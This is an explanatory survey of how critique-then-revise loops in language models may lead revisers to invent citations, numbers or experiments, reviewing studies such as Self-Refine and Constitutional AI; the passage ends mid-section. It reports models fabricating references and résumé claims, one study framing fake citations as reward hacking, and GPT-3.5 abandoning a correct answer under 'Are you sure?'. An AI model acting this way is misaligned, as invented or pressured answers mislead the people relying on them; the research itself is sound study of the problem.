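# How critique-then-revise loops push models to invent plausible specifics

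## What are critique-then-revise loops and invented specifics?

In a critique-then-revise loop, a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) writes a draft, a critic comments on it, and the model rewrites the draft in response. The cycle may then repeat. People use these loops on essays, résumés, computer code, research reports and scientific papers. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) traces the standard version to two systems from 2023. Of the 1,250 recent papers it surveys, the largest group, with 393 papers, covers these loops and other ways for a system to improve itself while in use.

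The revised text is often more detailed than the draft, and sometimes the model has invented part of that detail, such as a reference to a paper that doesn't exist, a percentage nobody measured, or an experiment nobody ran. The critic's request for more evidence may be the cause. But language models also make things up when no one has criticised them, so an invented reference in a revised text doesn't by itself show that the critique led to it.

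### One round of the loop

In symbols, one round is

y(t+1) = M(x, y(t), c(t))

Here x is the task plus any material that came with it, y(t) is the draft after t rounds, c(t) is the critique of that draft, and M is the reviser, the model that rewrites the draft. The critic is the model or person that writes c(t), and one model may be both critic and reviser.

Before the first round, the reviser writes a draft, y(0), from the task alone. The critic reads the task and y(0) and writes a critique, c(0). The reviser then receives the task, y(0) and c(0) and writes a new draft, y(1). The loop stops if it has reached a fixed limit or the critic finds no more problems. Otherwise, y(1) becomes the draft for the next round. Some versions also show the reviser every earlier draft and critique so that it doesn't repeat mistakes.

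*SELF-REFINE* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example in which one model is both writer and critic. A user mentions an interest in playing table tennis. The draft reply says only that it must be a great way to socialise and stay active. According to the critique, the reply gives no information about table tennis and shows little understanding of what the user needs. The rewrite adds that the sport takes quick reflexes and good hand-eye coordination, and asks whether the user has played before. The added detail is true, and the model could supply it because it is common knowledge.

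Suppose the draft is a résumé and the critique reads "give figures for the sales you achieved". If the figures are not in the task, the draft or the critique, the reviser cannot work them out from general knowledge. A request for detail that the reviser can neither know nor look up is an unsatisfiable request. The reviser can say that it lacks the figures, leave a placeholder (an explicit mark in the text that someone must supply a missing detail), or invent a number.

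### Where the critique comes from

In the simplest form, a model criticises its own draft, as in the table tennis example. Another form is Constitutional AI, a training method from the company Anthropic, in which a model checks its answers against a list of written principles and rewrites them to comply.

Reviews can play the same role. *Jr. AI Scientist*, a system that writes machine-learning papers, has AI reviewers assess each manuscript in a major conference's review format, then revises it to address their comments. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) lists "important parameter details are missing" as a typical comment. The system can answer that comment honestly only if the parameters are in its experiment files. The reviewer may also be a person. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues gave three language models 86 student essays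 with an expert's written comments on each and asked for revisions.

Deep research agents search the web and write long reports with citations. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) both describe revision by these agents using a formula of the same form as the one above. Here, though, M can fetch new material during a round, so it may be able to meet a request for evidence.

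Many of these critiques start from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a judge uses to score the text. In Chen and colleagues' scheme, a judge model marks each criterion as absent, partly covered or fully covered (0, 0.5 or 1), and the report's coverage score is the weighted average. The evaluators then pick a criterion that the report didn't fully cover, and another model turns that gap into a comment like one a user might write. The coverage score doesn't involve checking the report against sources, and factuality is scored separately.

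### Grounded and ungrounded critique

A grounded critique rests on something the critic checked, such as a search result, a data file or a test. An ungrounded critique is one the critic wrote without consulting sources, data, tools or records. *Interaction Scaling* (Li and Shi, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction, defining feedback as grounded when it is an instrument's observation, such as a failing test or a search result, and ungrounded when it is a model's opinion.

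*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) separates feedback that a model generates on its own responses from feedback that uses external information, and counts comments from humans and stronger models as external. Under the definition used here, however, a human reviewer who writes "this needs a citation" from memory has given an ungrounded critique.

Grounded feedback helps only with flaws the instrument can detect, a limit Li and Shi call the coverage principle. They asked a model to judge pictures of 15 rendered figures, and it passed 14 as perfect, although a direct measurement of the layout found only 3 of them clean. The flaws were already missing from the pictures the model received. Similarly, a search can confirm that a paper exists without showing whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

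It also matters whether the critic or the reviser has done the checking. A critic may search thoroughly and report that it found no support for a claim, but that gives the reviser no new facts to use. If the reviser has the data file open, even a lazy comment like "add evidence" can lead to a sound revision.

### Specifics, claims and support

A specific is a checkable detail: a citation, number, name, date, quotation or reported experiment. An invented specific is one that the reviser adds with no basis in the material it was given or in any source, even if the detail happens to be true. For example, if a model adds "proficient in Excel" to a résumé that never mentions Excel, it has invented that detail even if the candidate is proficient.

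The distinction between real and invented citations is fairly clear. *CiteAudit* (2026) counts a reference as hallucinated if it looks plausible but no authoritative record matches its essential details, such as title, authors, venue and year. Some citations, though, are only partly invented. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an analysis by Ansari of 100 fabricated citations in papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Ansari classed 66 as total fabrications and 27 as partly corrupted, with some details wrong.

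Counting invented specifics requires splitting the text into claims, which are statements small enough to check separately. A claim is supported if the supplied material or a named source backs it. Chen and colleagues use a model to extract the claims from a report, then a second step to label each one as supported, contradicted or insufficiently evidenced by the sources it cites. A claim with the last label may be invented, or the reviser may only have cited the wrong page.

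They then compute the supported share of all claims in the report. This is a reasonable measure of a whole report, but it can hide poorly supported additions in a revision because the old claims dilute the new ones. In a hypothetical example, a draft has 40 claims, 36 of them supported, and the revision keeps them all and adds 10 more, 4 of them supported. The overall share falls only from 90% to 80%, even though just 40% of the added claims are supported. That 40% is the new-claim support rate, the share of claims first appearing in the revision that are supported. It should be read alongside the number of new claims, since a revision that adds a single unsupported claim scores 0% but may do very little harm.

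A rewrite can also go wrong without adding new claims. In *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring*, Takano (2026) listed every claim in each test résumé, along with plausible qualifications the candidate did not have. With this key, a judge model could distinguish new unsupported claims from inflated versions of existing claims and from dropped qualifiers, such as "basic" in a description of a skill. Only the new claims count toward the new-claim support rate.

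### Faithfulness and factuality

Researchers call a language model's output a hallucination when it lacks faithfulness (agreement with the supplied material) or factuality (agreement with the world).

An answer can contradict its source and still be true. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, imagine giving a model a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and asking where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. Someone who studies summarisation would call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies general question answering would call it correct. Liu and colleagues conclude that any test for hallucination has to state what it takes as the truth and how to settle conflicts between sources. They also allow a third verdict, unknown, besides true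 and false.

The right standard depends on the task. A rewritten résumé should be faithful to the candidate's record, and true information about the world doesn't justify adding a certificate that isn't in that record. A research report needs factuality instead, because an agent that could add nothing beyond the user's question would be useless. Researchers use these terms inconsistently. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) counts both made-up detail and contradiction as faithfulness failures, and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes the field's taxonomies for overlapping.

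### One sentence, four rewrites

Here is a constructed example. A teacher is writing a note to colleagues, and the draft contains the sentence "AI editing tools often change what students meant to say." The supplied material includes the teacher's own tally: 9 of 31 students said that the edited version of their essay no longer made their point. The critique is "add evidence". Four possible rewrites:

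1. "In my class, 9 of 31 students said that the edited version no longer made their point."
2. "Abdulhai and colleagues found that language models shifted the meaning of student essays even when asked only to correct the grammar."
3. "A 2024 survey of 1,200 undergraduates found that 43% of AI-edited essays no longer expressed the writer's view."
4. "AI editing tools often change what students meant to say [evidence needed: a published study, or a count from our own classes]."

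Rewrite 1 uses a supplied fact and is faithful. Rewrite 2 goes beyond the supplied material, but the paper is real and reports that finding, so the claim is supported and factual. Rewrite 3 is the invention, because its survey exists only in this example. It gives a date, a sample size and a percentage, so a critic who doesn't check claims would probably prefer it to the other three. Rewrite 4 leaves a placeholder. *Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026) describes a system for writing scientific papers that does the same, marking gaps in the evidence for the human author to fill.

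Several other cases resemble rewrite 3 but differ from it. If the reviser had added "for instance, by softening a firm opinion into a balanced one", that would be honest elaboration, because it spells out what the sentence already meant and reports no particular event or measurement. If the teacher's draft had already said "19 of 31 students" by mistake and the rewrite repeated it, the error would have come from the draft, not the loop, though a better reviser would have checked the number against the tally. Comparing the claims in y(t) with those in y(t+1) is enough to tell an inherited error from a new one.

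The hardest case to spot is a real number attached to the wrong claim. In an experiment with 100 people, Abdulhai and colleagues found that heavy use of a language model was associated with a nearly 70% increase in the share of essays that stayed neutral on the question. If a reviser wrote "Abdulhai and colleagues found that AI editing changes the meaning of 70% of essays," the paper and the number would be real, but the claim would be false. Because the paper doesn't support the claim, it would lower the new-claim support rate just as rewrite 3 does. A tool that only checks whether references exist would miss the error.

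### What would show that the critique is to blame

To show that critique causes a model to invent specifics, a study needs to test whether the revised answer contains more invented specifics than both a neutral rewrite and a fresh, longer answer.

Models can add unsupported claims even when they rewrite without a critique. Takano had a model improve résumés for particular job descriptions, with no critic involved, and 58 of 60 outputs contained at least one unsupported claim, though a job description is arguably a wish list, so even this is not quite a neutral rewrite. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes a model that added new technical information when asked only to polish a peer review. Abdulhai and colleagues show a grammar-only edit that reversed a student's view of self-driving cars, changing a statement that the perks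 do not outweigh the cons into one that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits. They mainly measured shifts in meaning, however, and did not count invented specifics. They also found that the models strayed less with the expert's comments than without them, so a critique can keep a revision closer to the text.

Comparing a revision with a fresh answer matters partly because of length. If one claim in twenty is invented with or without a critique, a revision twice as long will contain twice as many invented claims, and the critique will have contributed only by making the text longer. The comparison also matters because some systems revise very little. The agent that Sabharwal and colleagues tested plans, searches and writes the whole report from scratch on every turn, so its "revision" is close to a new answer.

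*Revision or Re-Solving?* (Ning, Li and Yu, 2026) shows how much such controls can change the interpretation of a result. In the study, a weaker model answered questions and a stronger one revised the answers. With one pair of models, accuracy on 198 graduate-level science questions rose from 33.3% in the draft to 87.4% after revision. But the stronger model scored 89.9% when it answered from scratch and 90.4% when it "revised" an empty template, so the draft had contributed nothing measurable. The study measured accuracy on multiple-choice and programming tasks, but the same design can be used to study invention.

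A test would use the same task and model throughout and compare the draft with three other texts: a rewrite after a critique that asks for detail, a rewrite after a neutral instruction, and a fresh answer about as long as the critiqued rewrite. The neutral instruction could be the one Chen and colleagues use, "Please reflect on your current report and revise it", or, more strictly, a request to reword the draft without changing its content. Researchers would then count the invented specifics in each text, in total and per claim. If the fresh answer has as many as the critiqued rewrite, gentler critiques would probably change little for texts of that length. If extra invented specifics appear only after the critique, and mostly where the critic asked for something the reviser could not know, that would be good evidence that the critique caused them.

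## Why would asking for detail produce invention?

At least five mechanisms could plausibly lead a model to invent details when asked for more, and several can act on the same sentence. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that didn't use a critique-then-revise loop, so it can show that a mechanism is real but not how much it matters when a model rewrites a draft.

### The critic names a gap but doesn't fill it

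A critic who writes "give the sample size" points out a missing detail without supplying it. Whether the reviser can add it honestly depends on the detail. Some details are known, like the date of the French Revolution, which the model saw thousands of times in training and can write from memory. Others are findable. A model may not remember how many patients took part in a trial, but with a search tool it can open the paper and read the number. The rest are unknowable to the model, either because they exist only in someone's memory or private files, like the sales figures missing from a résumé, or because they don't exist, like the results of an experiment nobody ran.

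A reviser without a search tool can't look up the size of a trial, so it can't satisfy a request to "give the sample size". A critic who has only read the draft usually can't tell whether the reviser can get the missing information, and "add evidence" is worded the same whether it can or not.

The reviser also has to recognise when it lacks the information to answer. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested this with short questions about artworks and research papers, some fictitious and others real but obscure, such as papers with fewer than 50 citations. The models declined to answer more often when the item was fictitious than when it was obscure. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure paper leaves a few traces in the training data, so a guess has some chance of being right, while a fictitious paper leaves none. If so, the riskiest requests may be for details of things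 that appear only rarely in the training data.

Models don't always refuse requests involving fictitious items, though. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a benchmark of coding requests, found that models fabricated on 94% of prompts involving nonexistent npm packages (npm is a large public collection of JavaScript code). The request predicted the outcome more than twice as well as the identity of the model did.

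Small gaps seem harder to notice than large ones. In *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026), models ruled on eligibility cases, some of which lacked one to four critical facts, making "inconclusive" the right answer. Almost all the models scored below 35% on the incomplete cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 7% right when one fact was missing, while GPT-5.2 got 70% right when four were. A reviser may notice a gap more easily than these models did, because a critique points to it and the cases did not.

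*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) reports the closest direct test of what a request for detail does. Twelve open-weight models answered 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine. A third of the questions called for well-known works, a third called for obscure ones, and a third had no correct citation. The main results are for the nine models that had gone through post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions. About 34% of their answers contained a fabricated citation when the prompt was plain, compared with about 74% when it asked for at least two citations. When the prompt instead asked for a thorough answer of similar length without mentioning sources, 45% did. Length would therefore explain about 11 points of the 40-point rise.

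The size of that effect depends on the scoring. Under the checking rules Naboulsi fixed in advance, the figure with citations requested was 57%. The 74% includes a later correction for fake citations that the automatic check had passed as real. The gap between the citation prompt and the length prompt is 13 points by the first method and 28 by the second. The study also scored answers by whether they contained at least one fake citation, so an answer with two citations had two chances to be counted. Adjusting for the number of citations shrank the effect but didn't remove it.

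Ordinary instruction-following may be enough to explain the result, as Naboulsi acknowledges. Base models, which haven't had post-training, rarely cited anything, and three of the four in the extended study fabricated less when asked for citations. Telling the twelve models that it was better to admit uncertainty than to guess also cut the share of answers with any citation from about two-thirds to about one-third. The study tested no frontier models, and it asked for citations in the first prompt rather than in a critique, though "cite at least two sources" is the sort of request critics make.

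Models can also add unsupported detail when the request is reasonable. In *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one model rewrite questions about a source passage to make another model's answers stray from it. One tactic was to ask for detail beyond the passage, as in "Can you elaborate on Mississippi's secession from the Union". This was rare compared with cutting the source text or deleting instructions to check the answer, and the researchers didn't measure its effect separately. But 219 of the rewritten questions passed checks that the passage could answer them and that they asked for nothing beyond it, and Mistral-7B, a small model, still gave unsupported claims in its answers to 89 of those.

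### Each added detail can be wrong

For any two statements A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Adding a detail to a claim can't make it more likely to be true. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) uses the example of a sentence giving Amelia Earhart's nationality, profession and exact date of birth, July 24, 1897. A model may assign a high probability to her being an American aviator and a lower one to the date. Suppose it has a 95% chance of being right that she was born in July 1897 and, if so, an 80% chance of being right about the day. The chance that the full date is right is 0.95 × 0.80, or 76%.

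The two sides are equal when B is certain given A (or when A is impossible). So adding a detail that the reviser has checked barely lowers the probability that the whole claim is true. If the reviser copies the day from a reliable encyclopedia, for example, the 80% rises to nearly 100%.

The same arithmetic makes a text less likely to be entirely true as it adds claims. If each claim has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that ten claims are all true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For twenty claims it is about 36%. But the error rate per claim hasn't changed, so this mechanism gives no reason to expect the new claims to be less likely to be true than the old ones.

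An unnecessary detail can spoil a good answer. In February 2023, Google's chatbot Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the "very first pictures" of an exoplanet, a planet outside our solar system. Such pictures had existed for nearly two decades, and Google's parent company lost roughly $100 billion in market value as the mistake drew attention. Goren and colleagues point out that Bard would have been correct if it had said only that the telescope has taken pictures of exoplanets. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) argues that many failures of AI agents are failures of specificity, in which the answer is more precise than the evidence allows. A critic who asks for more precision pushes the reviser toward this kind of failure, and so does scoring that rewards a confident guess over an admission of ignorance.

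### The model runs out of facts

The error rate per claim could also rise with length, if a model starts with the facts it is most likely to get right. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They asked it for biographies of 183 people of varying fame, each at around 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 words, and kept the rest of the prompt the same. An automatic checker split each biography into single facts and compared each one with a Wikipedia page, then ran a Google search if the page didn't support it. Facts that neither source supported counted as errors. On 786 facts that people had also checked, the checker agreed with the human majority 89% of the time.

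Factual precision, the share of facts with support, was 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at about 500. We can estimate the precision of the added text by assuming that facts grow in proportion to words, with 100 facts per 100 words for simplicity. The 100-word version then has 94.5 supported facts and the 200-word version has 184.4, so the second hundred words added 89.9 supported facts out of 100, or about 90%. By the same method, the next 300 words added 268.1 out of 300, or about 89%. This estimate is rough because each longer biography was a new text, not an extension of the shorter one.

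On these figures, the error rate nearly doubles after the first hundred words, from 5.5% to about 10%, and then barely changes. The 500-word version has five times as many facts as the 100-word version and eight to nine times as many errors. Most of the extra errors come from the larger number of facts, and the rest from the higher error rate.

Precision declines only slightly when the model knows the subject. Even in the biographies, about nine in ten of the added facts had support. Zhao and colleagues also asked for descriptions of 140 things that weren't people, such as the Hendra virus. Precision fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500, which implies 96.6% for the added 400 words. If a critic asks for more about a well-documented virus, most of what the reviser adds will probably be true. This doesn't carry over to a résumé, where the model may know nothing about the applicant beyond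 what is on the page.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether early errors cause later ones, which could explain the decline. An unsupported fact was slightly more likely to be followed by another (a correlation of about 0.1), but they found no detectable link to facts further on. They also planted errors in opening sentences, for example by changing Harrison Ford's birth date from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943, and let the model continue. The planted errors lowered precision in the first sentence from 97.1% to 83.0%, but precision in the rest of the biography barely changed, at 90.8% after the original openings and 91.2% after the altered ones.

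The other possibility was that models get worse simply because more text precedes what they are writing. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o write a 200-word section on each person's career after a section on early life, and varied the length of the early-life section. Precision in the career section was 92.5% when the early-life section was about 100 words long and 92.3% when it was about 400.

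The remaining explanation was that the model runs out of facts. Zhao and colleagues compared 400 words on a single topic with 400 words split between two topics, and combined the results so that both conditions covered the same topics at the same total length. For early life and career, precision was 86.0% with one topic at a time and 88.3% with two. Splitting the text raised precision by two to three points for every pair of topics. They conclude that the model exhausts its more reliable knowledge and starts to fill in the rest.

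The evidence for this is indirect, and one of their own examples fits it awkwardly. In a 100-word biography of an Indian judge, Nisar Ahmad Kakru, the model dated his term as chief justice from February 2010. In the 200-word version, it wrongly put his appointment in 2009. The model dated the appointment in both versions, so it was unreliable about the date rather than short of things to say about the appointment. More detail also doesn't always bring a higher error rate. On legal questions, Fan and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 cited 647 different references with reasoning off and 920 with reasoning set to high, yet the share of hallucinated claims fell from 46.4% to 25.7%.

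### Errors in the draft carry over

A reviser reads the draft before rewriting it, and mistakes in the draft can lead the reviser to make similar ones. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles. The models saw the problem either alone or with one or two wrong solutions, which they were told to check before writing their own. Seeing wrong solutions typically lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points, with much larger drops in some small models than in the leading ones. On hard problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, fell from 58.6% to 20.5% when it saw one wrong draft. GPT-5 fell from 91.1% to 84.8%, and Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99.4%.

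Telling the open models outright that the draft was wrong didn't solve the problem. Cheng and colleagues studied this with the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. They drew each attempt as a tree of operations and counted the edits needed to turn one tree into another. Attempts written after seeing a wrong draft were closer to that draft than attempts made from scratch. The models seemed to reuse the draft's structure even in new attempts. But these tasks have right answers and no citations, so the results don't show that a bad draft leads to invented specifics.

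Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, report a similar effect in GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With wrong answers already in the conversation, performance dropped by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding. Across their experiments, it dropped by at least another 14% as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five. The user in their set-up never corrects the model. Much like that user, a critic who asks only for more detail leaves the mistaken claim uncorrected.

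Loops that show the reviser all its earlier drafts may make this worse. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes "self-conditioning", in which a model's past errors lead to more errors on long, repetitive tasks. Prompting the model to check itself didn't fully fix this, but showing it only the most recent turns helped. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), letting the model reason before it answers removes self-conditioning. But reasoning doesn't always prevent the harm from bad drafts, since the contextual drag experiments also used reasoning models.

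A fake citation may be especially harmful in a draft. *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis* (Mao, Kaushik and colleagues, 2026) introduces FalseCite, a collection of 82,000 false claims. Models were given the claims both with and without a made-up attribution, such as "Experts at PopCulture.com claim that". GPT-4o-mini hallucinated in 24% of its responses to the bare claims, 64% when a randomly chosen source was attached, and 61% when the source suited the topic. The rates for two smaller models, Falcon-7B and Mistral-7B, rose by 8 to 19 points. By analogy, a citation invented in the first round of a loop could encourage the reviser to build on it in the second.

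The size of that effect is uncertain. The three models are small or old, and the researchers took the false claims from public datasets, not from a model's draft. GPT-4.1 judged the responses without internet access. It was about 75% accurate on a standard hallucination test, and in one of the researchers' examples it accepted a made-up Wall Street Journal citation because the citation seemed plausible.

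A false birth date did little harm in the biographies, probably because nothing later in them depended on the date. Wrong drafts and fake citations did much more harm in the other experiments, where the model had to respond to the false claim itself or solve the same problem again. Asking a model to support a claim creates the same situation, because the new text has to be about the point that may be wrong.

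### Being asked to reconsider suggests a mistake

People seldom ask "Are you sure?" about an answer they are happy with, so the question itself can suggest that something is wrong. An early study, *Understanding the Effects of Iterative Prompting on Truthfulness* (Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju, 2024), gave GPT-3.5 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and asked "Are you sure?" after it answered. Accuracy fell from about 70% to about 45% after one round and stayed low over ten. In one case, the model correctly answered that Canada is independent. When asked if it was sure, it apologised and answered that Canada is part of the United Kingdom.

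Two reworded prompts removed the decline. One repeated the original question, and the other asked the model to gather relevant facts and then answer again. With both, accuracy rose over the rounds from about 69% to about 74%. Krishna and colleagues link the original decline to apologies, which opened every reply to "Are you sure?" But 44% of replies to the repeated question also began with an apology, and accuracy was just as good as with the other prompt, which drew none. The apologies may therefore have resulted from the model giving way rather than caused it. The study tested GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, and had it choose from fixed options, which left no room to invent a source. It still shows that the wording of a second request can determine whether accuracy rises or falls.

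Later work found that models give way too readily to disagreement but also tend to keep an answer they can see. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then showed them the supposed answer of another model with a stated accuracy. The models gave opposing advice more weight than agreeing advice, which didn't match how the probabilities should combine. But Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when its first answer was visible, compared with 32.5% when it was hidden.

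A reviser usually sees both its own draft and a criticism, so these tendencies conflict. If the criticism asks for evidence, the reviser can satisfy both by keeping its claim and adding a source. This is a conjecture, because Kumaran and colleagues gave the models two options and no opportunity to add anything.

The assumptions built into a request probably matter too. In *Refusing the Impossible*, the important difference between phrasings was whether the request sounded already approved or like an open question. Requests that cited pressure from a deadline or a senior colleague fell in between. By analogy, "cite the study that shows this" assumes the study exists, while "is there a study on this?" allows for a no.

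### Which mechanisms need a critique?

The table lists what each mechanism predicts for the three kinds of text in the test proposed earlier. These are not measured results.

| Mechanism | Fresh long answer | Neutral rewrite | Rewrite after a request for detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone names a gap without filling it | Only if the task asks for the missing detail | No | Yes |
| More details give more chances of error | Yes | Only if the text grows | Yes |
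| The model runs out of facts | Yes | Only if the text grows | Yes |
| Errors in the draft carry over | No, as there is no earlier draft | Yes | Yes, especially if the critic wants support for the error |
| Being asked to reconsider suggests a mistake | No | Perhaps slightly | Yes |

In any long answer, a model can run out of facts and has more chances to make errors, and any kind of rewriting can carry errors over. The mechanism most specific to critiques is the suggestion that the answer contains a mistake. An unfilled gap can also come from the original task, as when Naboulsi asked for citations in the first prompt.

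Requests that come from a critique may be harder to meet than ordinary tasks. If a model's first draft contains the facts it recalls most reliably, a critic listing what the draft lacks will tend to pick out facts the model can't recall.

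## What do studies of self-refinement, constitutional revision and feedback show?

Most studies of critique-then-revise loops measure whether a judge prefers the revised text or whether it contains the right answer. Few check the claims the reviser added, so although the studies show a lot about how readily models act on criticism, they provide little evidence about whether models make things up to do so.

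### Self-Refine and preference scores

Madaan and colleagues built Self-Refine, the 2023 system behind the table tennis example, from three prompts, one each for the first draft, the feedback and the rewrite. Each prompt contains worked examples for the model to imitate. The feedback is meant to be "actionable and specific", which means that it names a concrete change that would probably improve the text and points to particular phrases. An example is "Avoid repeated calculations in the for loop", as opposed to "Improve the efficiency of the code".

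A critic can be specific about the draft without asking for specifics, for example by telling the reviser to delete an exact phrase. But a comment like "name the study you mention in the second sentence" points to a specific sentence and also asks the reviser to supply a specific detail.

Madaan and colleagues tested the system on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, using up to four rounds. The gains were especially large where judges scored the output by preference. On dialogue replies, GPT-4's score rose from 25.4 to 74.6. Each model's two scores on this task add up to 100, so they appear to be shares of a head-to-head comparison. If so, the judge preferred the refined reply about three times as often as the draft, but the score doesn't measure how good either reply was.

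It also doesn't show whether the replies were true. People compared a subset of the outputs blind, and GPT-4 served as a second judge. Its reported correlation with human preferences on dialogue was 71%. The researchers report no separate check of the facts. A made-up figure for the number of players worldwide might even have raised the table tennis reply's score.

On math problems, which have right answers, self-refinement raised GPT-4's accuracy only from 92.9% to 93.1%. The critic was the weak point, since ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the problems was that everything looked good. The gains exceeded five points when an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong.

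In another task, the model had to write a sentence containing 20 to 30 given concepts, and GPT-4's score rose from 15 to 45. Pointing out a missing concept is a request for more content, but the reviser can always comply because the task lists the concepts.

Specific feedback did better than generic feedback in all three tasks where the researchers compared them. The difference was largest for reversing the sentiment of a text, where ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. The scores for code optimisation were much closer, at 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8 respectively. These results are a good reason to make critiques specific, as long as the reviser has the facts the task depends on.

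### Constitutional AI revises to remove harm

The critiques in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) mostly call for removing content. The researchers started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. The model answered, criticised its answer and then rewrote it. A typical pair of instructions was to find ways in which the answer was harmful, unethical or illegal, and then to remove that content. The researchers wrote 16 such pairs, called principles, and drew one at random for each of the four rounds per prompt.

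In one example, someone asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app called VeryEasyHack. The critique says that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. The rewrite drops the app and advises against hacking, so it has fewer specifics than the draft.

The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) a model on the revisions so that it would give similar answers without the loop. They used revisions from all four rounds on 182,831 prompts and mixed in ordinary helpful answers to keep the model useful. In a second stage, they rewarded the model for answers that another model judged to follow the principles.

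Bai and colleagues scored the revisions with preference models, which are trained on human judgements to predict which answer people would choose. Harmlessness scores rose with each revision, while helpfulness scores fell. When the researchers read the revisions, they found that the first almost always removed most of the harmful content and that the benefit of later ones was less obvious.

Unusually, the study also tested whether the critiques were necessary, by having the model revise its answers without them. Small models' revisions were more harmless with a critique than without one, but for large models the difference was barely noticeable. In samples from the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, the researchers found that the critiques "often made inaccurate or overstated criticisms", but the revisions were still generally more harmless than the original answers. The researchers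 kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent.

Inaccurate critiques may do harm under other revision instructions. Here, the instruction told the model to remove harmful content whether or not a critique came first, so a bad critique couldn't change the basic aim, and the version without a critique wasn't a neutral rewrite. If the model is told only to fix the problems a critic found, and the critic wrongly says that a paragraph lacks evidence, the model could add unnecessary material as a direct result.

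Bai and colleagues didn't count factual claims in the revisions, and no later study appears to have counted invented facts in constitutional revisions. The closest is *Frontier Language Models are not Robust to Adversarial Arithmetic* (2023), which tested models on sums accompanied by text meant to induce a wrong answer. The constitution required the reviser to refuse requests to depart from the facts and to disregard details that contradicted what it knew. With a strong enough reviser, this made PaLM 2-S, a Google model, almost as robust as a version specially trained to resist such attacks. But the study scored whether the arithmetic was correct, and a sum gives the reviser little reason to invent a source.

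*Reflect* (2026) uses a constitution at every step of critique and revision. For comparison, it also adapts Self-Refine so that the critiques and quality scores refer to the constitution. Again, the target is agreement with the principles. A constitution could include a rule against adding unsupported facts, but how well it would work is an open question.

### Five tests from 2025

Later studies used stronger models and a wider range of tasks. *ReFeed* (Yun, Oh and colleagues, 2025) is about revising summaries. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces CorrectBench, a comparison of 11 self-correction methods. *REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests 34 models on 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including mathematics, law and the humanities. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (Javaji, Gauri and Zhu, 2025) follows ideas, code and mathematical solutions over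 12 turns. In *Writing as a testbed for open ended agents* (Gooding, Lopez-Rivilla and Grefenstette, 2025), three models revise documents over 10 steps.

| Study | What the feedback asked for | What the researchers scored | Did they check the added claims? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | Corrections, missing key facts, fewer needless details | Faithfulness, completeness and conciseness | Yes, against the document, but together with the old claims |
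| Tie and colleagues | It varied by method; one asked for an answer "richer in detail" | Final answers and working code | No |
| Lee, Kim and colleagues | Either nothing in particular or the checklist items that the answer had missed | Share of checklist items met | Only where a checklist item covered them |
| Javaji and colleagues | General improvement, or a named quality such as novelty, speed or more detail | Correct answers and code, and the quality of ideas | No |
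| Gooding and colleagues | Whatever edits the models had suggested | Whether the edit matched the instruction, and how raters liked the result | Not separately |

### When the missing material is available

The summary study comes closest to measuring whether asking a model for more leads it to invent details. Yun and colleagues had a small model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, revise a summary using the original document and feedback on the summary. GPT-4o then scored the revision on measures that included faithfulness to the document and completeness, the share of the document's key facts that the summary includes.

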